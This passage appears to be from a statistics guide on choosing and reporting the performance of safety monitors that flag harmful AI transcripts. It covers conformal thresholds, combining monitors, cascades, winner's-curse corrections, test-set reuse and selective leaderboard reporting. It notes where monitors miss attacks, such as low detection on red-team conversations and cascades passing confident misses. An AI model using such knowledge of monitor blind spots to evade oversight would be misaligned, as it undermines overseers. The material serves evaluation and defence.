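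Conformal risk control (CRC) sets the threshold. If k of n safe calibration outputs would set off an alarm, CRC requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) to stay within the chosen limit. With 100 safe outputs and a 5% limit, it allows up to four false alarms. The false alarm rate then stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, although the rate for any particular threshold may exceed it. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit small.

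The next table gives approximate results from *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary on a DeepLearning.AI site, at a 20% limit on false alarms. The last two columns show how much of an unsafe answer or conversation had passed before the alarm.

| Test set | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Passed before alarm, CRC Monitor | Passed before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
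| Maths answers by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful answers) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming (attack conversations) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple monitor, CRC Monitor, did about as well as e-valuator on three of the four sets, so a team could reasonably prefer it for its lower cost and earlier alarms. On the attack conversations, it caught far fewer, 32% compared with e-valuator's 54%. Whether that rules it out depends on when the harm occurs. If the harm comes only at the end, for instance when the model gives working instructions, CRC Monitor prevents 32% of it and e-valuator prevents 54%. If harm builds up evenly over a conversation and an alarm stops the rest, the share prevented is the share of attacks caught times the average share of the conversation left after the alarm.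 That is 0.32 × 0.74 for CRC Monitor and 0.54 × 0.45 for e-valuator, or about 24% for both.

Switching to a source of scores that needed less computation lowered the detection rate much more than simplifying how the monitor used the scores. On Mistral's maths answers, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the probabilities Mistral gave to the words it wrote, which took almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%.

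### Combine candidates instead of choosing

The team could also run A and B together and flag a transcript when either one does. A missed 12 transcripts and B caught 6 of those, so the pair misses 6. Because the pair flags everything A flags, it can never catch fewer transcripts than A does. This makes it unfair to compare the pair with A alone, even though an exact McNemar test would be significant, with six discordant cases to none (p = 0.031).

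The pair also raises every false alarm that either monitor raises. Each monitor raised 10 on the 1,000 harmless transcripts, so the pair raises between 10 and 20, depending on how many they share. For a fair comparison, the team can either lower A's threshold until A raises as many false alarms as the pair, or make both of the pair's thresholds stricter until the pair raises only 10 and leave A unchanged. The pair is also a new candidate. Of the ten pairs that five monitors can form, A with B missed the fewest on these transcripts, so the team should check the result on new ones.

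Karne found little benefit from combining monitors. Its seven monitors form 21 pairs. When a flag from either monitor was enough to flag a request, the pairs let through as many of the requests answered by the protected model as the best single monitor did. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair. All seven monitors were weakest on these requests, and a pair can't make up for a weakness both monitors share. In the invented example, A and B missed 6 of the same transcripts, but would have missed only about 2 of the same ones if their mistakes were unrelated.

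Averaging has a much better record in economic forecasting. *Forecasting with Many Models* (Samuels and Sekkel, 2013), a Bank of Canada working paper, used 126 simple models to forecast US growth, employment, industrial production, housing starts and inflation. It discarded the weaker models using a model confidence set, based on each model's errors over the previous 20 quarters, and averaged the forecasts of the rest.

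For most of these indicators, the average was most accurate when it included only models with an MCS p-value above a cutoff between 30% and 60%. This is far stricter than the usual 5% or 10%, because the aim was accurate forecasts, which didn't require high confidence that the best model was still in the set. With a 50% cutoff and the T-R statistic, the invented team would drop D and E and combine A, B and C.

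Discarding a fixed share of models also helped, but only when Samuels and Sekkel discarded most of them. Keeping about the best 10% reduced the mean squared error by around 25% compared with averaging all 126. The confidence set gave good results over a wider range of settings. They chose their 50% cutoff after seeing which values worked best on the same data, which somewhat overstates its benefit. Nearby cutoffs gave similar gains, however. In their simulations, discarding models helped most when a few predictors were strong and many were nearly useless. They expected no gain when all predictors were equally good.

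This evidence applies more directly to risk models than to monitors. Under squared error or the Brier score, an averaged prediction never has a higher loss than the average loss of the individual predictions, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate has no such guarantee, and averaging a good monitor with a poor one can easily lower it.

If a monitor takes too much compute to run on everything, the team can run a lighter monitor first and use the heavier one only for unclear cases. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds such a cascade into a single probe, which starts with a simple linear calculation and adds more complex terms only if the result is still uncertain. On a public set of harmful prompts, these probes matched or beat conventional neural-network probes of the same size. A cascade can still miss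 an attack that the first stage passes with high confidence, so the team should measure the detection rate of the whole cascade rather than the heavier monitor alone.

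## Report the chosen candidate's performance without exaggeration

Monitor A caught 88 of the 100 harmful transcripts, but its long-run detection rate is probably lower than 88%, because the team chose A for scoring highest in this sample. Each score depends partly on luck, and a lucky score is more likely to be the highest. The winner's score therefore overstates its long-run rate on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Each monitor's score would be right on average if the team had picked that monitor in advance.

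### How large the bias is

Suppose five monitors all have a true detection rate of 80% and make errors independently. On 100 transcripts, each score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is about 84.7%, even though the monitor with that score will catch only 80% of future attacks.

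The table shows the average bias in points for other numbers of equally good monitors.

| Monitors | 100 transcripts, independent errors | 100 transcripts, correlation 0.5 | 400 transcripts, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

Correlation between the monitors' scores reduces the bias because shared luck, such as an unusually easy set of transcripts, raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which monitor scores highest. If the correlation is r, the bias is √(1−r) times what it would be with uncorrelated scores.

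The bias also shrinks when one candidate is far ahead, since it would win even with an unlucky sample. If the five monitors' observed rates were their true rates, the top score in a new sample of 100 would be about 1.7 points too high on average. If A, B, C and D were equally good, the top score would be about 3 points too high on average.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, studied an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. In San Jose, the training raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But correcting the San Jose estimate hardly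 changed it, and Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the disappointing replication.

### Test the winner on new cases

The cleanest remedy is a fresh test set. Only A has to be run on it, and the ordinary Wilson interval is valid again because the new transcripts weren't used to choose A. If A's true rate is around 86%, a margin of ±5 points requires about 185 new harmful transcripts. They should come from the same source as the first 100, or the team can't tell whether a lower score reflects the winner's curse or harder attacks.

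If new cases are unavailable, the team can split the sample before looking at any scores, using 50 transcripts to choose a monitor and the other 50 to measure the score it reports. This removes the bias but makes both steps less precise. The standard error of A's score rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points. If the observed rates were the true rates, the chance that A scores highest would fall from about 65% to 55%. In the simulations by Andrews and colleagues, using half the data to choose the training site reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by over 25%.

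Rotating the split, as in cross-validation, wastes less data. The team divides the transcripts into five parts and holds out a different part in each of five rounds. In each round, it picks the monitor that scores highest on the other four parts and records that monitor's score on the held-out part. The average of the five recorded scores estimates how well a monitor chosen this way performs. It isn't an estimate for A in particular, because the team may pick B in some rounds.

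For a team that trains its own probes, the same idea is called nested cross-validation. The team splits its data into five parts. In each outer round, it uses cross-validation on four parts to choose the design and its settings, then tests the result on the fifth. It has to repeat the whole selection in every round, including any choice of features or thresholds. If the inner cross-validation also uses five parts, the team trains every design 25 times instead of five.

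Reporting the winner's ordinary cross-validation score instead would reintroduce the winner's curse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, also argue that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. A noisy criterion can lead to a worse choice as well as an inflated score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that the choice was not made worse in this way in about 60% of tuning runs. Some flexible models did substantially worse when a single holdout set was used for selection, but more thorough resampling largely solved the problem.

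### Correct the score without new cases

Shrinkage moves each score towards the average of all the candidates, and moves it further when the scores are noisy compared with the differences between them. A simple version for the five monitors lowers A's score from 88% to about 87%. Without E, whose low score widens the spread between monitors, A's corrected score would be 86%. The correction depends on which monitors the team includes, and five monitors give only a rough estimate of the spread.

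Shrinkage can also give misleading intervals. Andrews and colleagues simulated a search for American neighbourhoods where poor children later earn more. They used a common form of shrinkage that assumes differences are normally distributed, and its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

The bootstrap can estimate the bias more directly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use this procedure:

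1. Draw m test cases with replacement, where m is smaller than the full sample size n. They use n^0.9, which is 63 for 100 transcripts.
2. Find the top scorer in the resample, and subtract its original score from its score in the resample.
3. Average this excess over several thousand resamples and multiply by √(m/n).

An ordinary bootstrap with 100 transcripts would treat A's observed lead as real, although part of it may be luck. Smaller resamples are noisier, so small leads matter less. The last step rescales the result to the full sample size. For the invented team, a normal approximation to this procedure gives a correction of about 2 points, which brings A's score to 86%.

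When Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated benchmarks with known true scores, it reduced the winner's average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. They also split 14 real benchmarks in half many times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They caution that the method may leave some bias or correct too much when the true gaps are about as large as the sampling noise, which may well be the case for A, B and C.

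### Intervals that allow for the choice

A corrected score still needs an interval. The simplest solution is to calculate intervals that cover all five monitors at once. With a Bonferroni correction, each monitor gets a 99% interval, and the chosen monitor's interval is valid however the team chose it. A's Wilson interval widens modestly, from 80.2%–93.0% to 77.2%–94.1%. With hundreds of candidates the intervals widen more, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) offers a method that concentrates precision on the winner and its closest rivals.

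Conditional intervals give a stronger guarantee. Among the samples in which A wins, a 95% conditional interval contains A's true rate 95% of the time. To achieve this, the calculation has to account for A being chosen only when it beats B.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple form of the rule for independent candidates. We can reject a claim such as "the winner's detection rate is at most 75%" only if the winner's p-value is smaller than the error level times the runner-up's p-value for the same claim. This is hard to achieve when the two candidates perform similarly, because their p-values are then close.

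The next table applies the rule to A's 88 catches, as if each monitor had reviewed its own 100 transcripts. It shows the one-sided 95% lower bound on A's true detection rate.

| Caught by the runner-up | Ordinary bound for A | Conditional bound for A |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 81% | 60% |
| 87 | 81% | 25% |
| 88 (A wins on a coin toss) | 81% | 0% |

With a tie, the conditional bound gives the team no information. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that in other settings the interval can be infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues developed hybrid intervals, which prevent this. Their method starts with a very cautious interval that covers all the candidates at once, then applies the conditional correction and keeps the result within that interval. Coverage holds on average over all the candidates that might have won, but not for each possible winner separately.

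In the neighbourhood study, ordinary intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, hybrid ones 3.58 and conditional ones 21.46. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless someone needs the conditional guarantee. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) keeps that guarantee but adds some randomness to the choice of candidate, which narrows the intervals but risks choosing a slightly worse candidate. For five monitors, the Bonferroni interval is narrow enough that the team hardly needs a more elaborate method.

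### Reusing one test set for months

These corrections assume that the team chose all its candidates before the test. During development, a team more often runs a monitor, reads its misses, changes the prompt and runs it again on the same transcripts. Each new version then depends on earlier results, which statisticians call adaptive reuse.

In theory, adaptive reuse can inflate a score far more than picking the best of a fixed list. If 100 detectors guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases, the best will score about 63%. But an analyst who sees all the scores can reverse every detector that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 100. On average, the vote will be right on about 79% of the test cases and 50% of new ones. With 10,000 test cases, the same method would score only about 53% on the test.

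Replication studies found much less damage than this. Researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. Scores fell, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). The drop came mostly from differences between the old and new images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little sign of overfitting to the test data. One explanation is that successive models make similar mistakes, so testing many of them gives fewer chances of a lucky high score than testing the same number of unrelated models would.

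Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose each model's settings once by its validation score and once, against the usual rule, by its test score. Test tuning gave a significant advantage after trying about three settings on the small benchmarks and 13 on CIFAR-10. But the average advantage was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed when all of them were tuned the same way.

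That is reassuring for rankings, but less so for the score a team reports, because tuning on the test set always inflates the score, while variation between runs averages out. The smallest dataset also had 2,767 examples to divide between training, tuning and testing, far more than the invented team's 100 harmful transcripts.

A small safety set is more vulnerable in other ways too. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test set with many possible labels is harder to overfit, but most safety sets have only two, harmful and harmless. Confidentiality keeps the transcripts out of other developers' training data but also prevents outsiders from collecting a matching set and checking the scores. When harmful cases are scarce, the team has a strong incentive to reuse the ones it has.

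*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that cross-validation and the bootstrap don't solve this problem, because the developers have already learned from the cases being resampled. It proposes a reusable holdout, which limits what each query reveals and adds noise to the answers. With 100 transcripts, the noise needed for a useful guarantee would probably hide most real improvements. A small team can more easily withhold some transcripts until the final test and log every run on the others. It can also have someone outside the development team run the tests and tell the developers only whether a new version beat the previous best by a set margin.

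### Selective reporting on AI leaderboards

Public leaderboard scores may include luck that readers can't see. Singh and colleagues documented private testing of model variants on Chatbot Arena and also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from that noise. Both intervals were about ±20 points. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with independent errors and published the best score, it would be about 20 points too high on average.

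Arena's (2026) leaderboard rules now require developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested before release is the one they will release. This stops a developer from advertising one model with another's score, but it doesn't by itself correct the score of a model chosen as the best of several variants.

If a developer doesn't disclose how many variants it tried, a reader can still ask how many it would take to undermine a claim. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates this for a model's lead over a competitor. The number depends on how similar the variants are. In the paper's examples, 27 correlated variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The top model on one version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. With a Bonferroni correction, this lead would remain significant if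 the model's developer had tried up to 11 variants, but not 27.

Most leads on that leaderboard were too small for hidden variants to matter. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 failed even an uncorrected test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that selection inflated the leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The largest inflation they found was 3.9 points, on a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models.

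### A report for the five monitors

A reader needs to know what the team compared, what the data could separate and how the choice affects the score. The invented team can fit this into one paragraph:

We compared five monitors, A to E, on 100 harmful transcripts and ran no other versions on them. We had decided beforehand to compare detection rates, with each monitor's threshold set to flag 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts. Exact McNemar tests with a Bonferroni correction eliminated E and left A, B, C and D in the 90% model confidence set. We chose A because it caught the most harmful transcripts, 88, and all five monitors cost about the same, but we have not shown that it is better than B, C or D. We estimate A's detection rate at 86%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 94%, both adjusted because we picked the top scorer of five. Its true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.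 We will test A on about 185 new harmful transcripts before we quote a final detection rate.

If the team doesn't trust the 2-point correction, it can leave out the 86% and say that it needs the new transcripts for an unbiased estimate. It should then report the new result separately. Pooling all 285 transcripts would give a narrower interval, but about a third of the original bias would remain.
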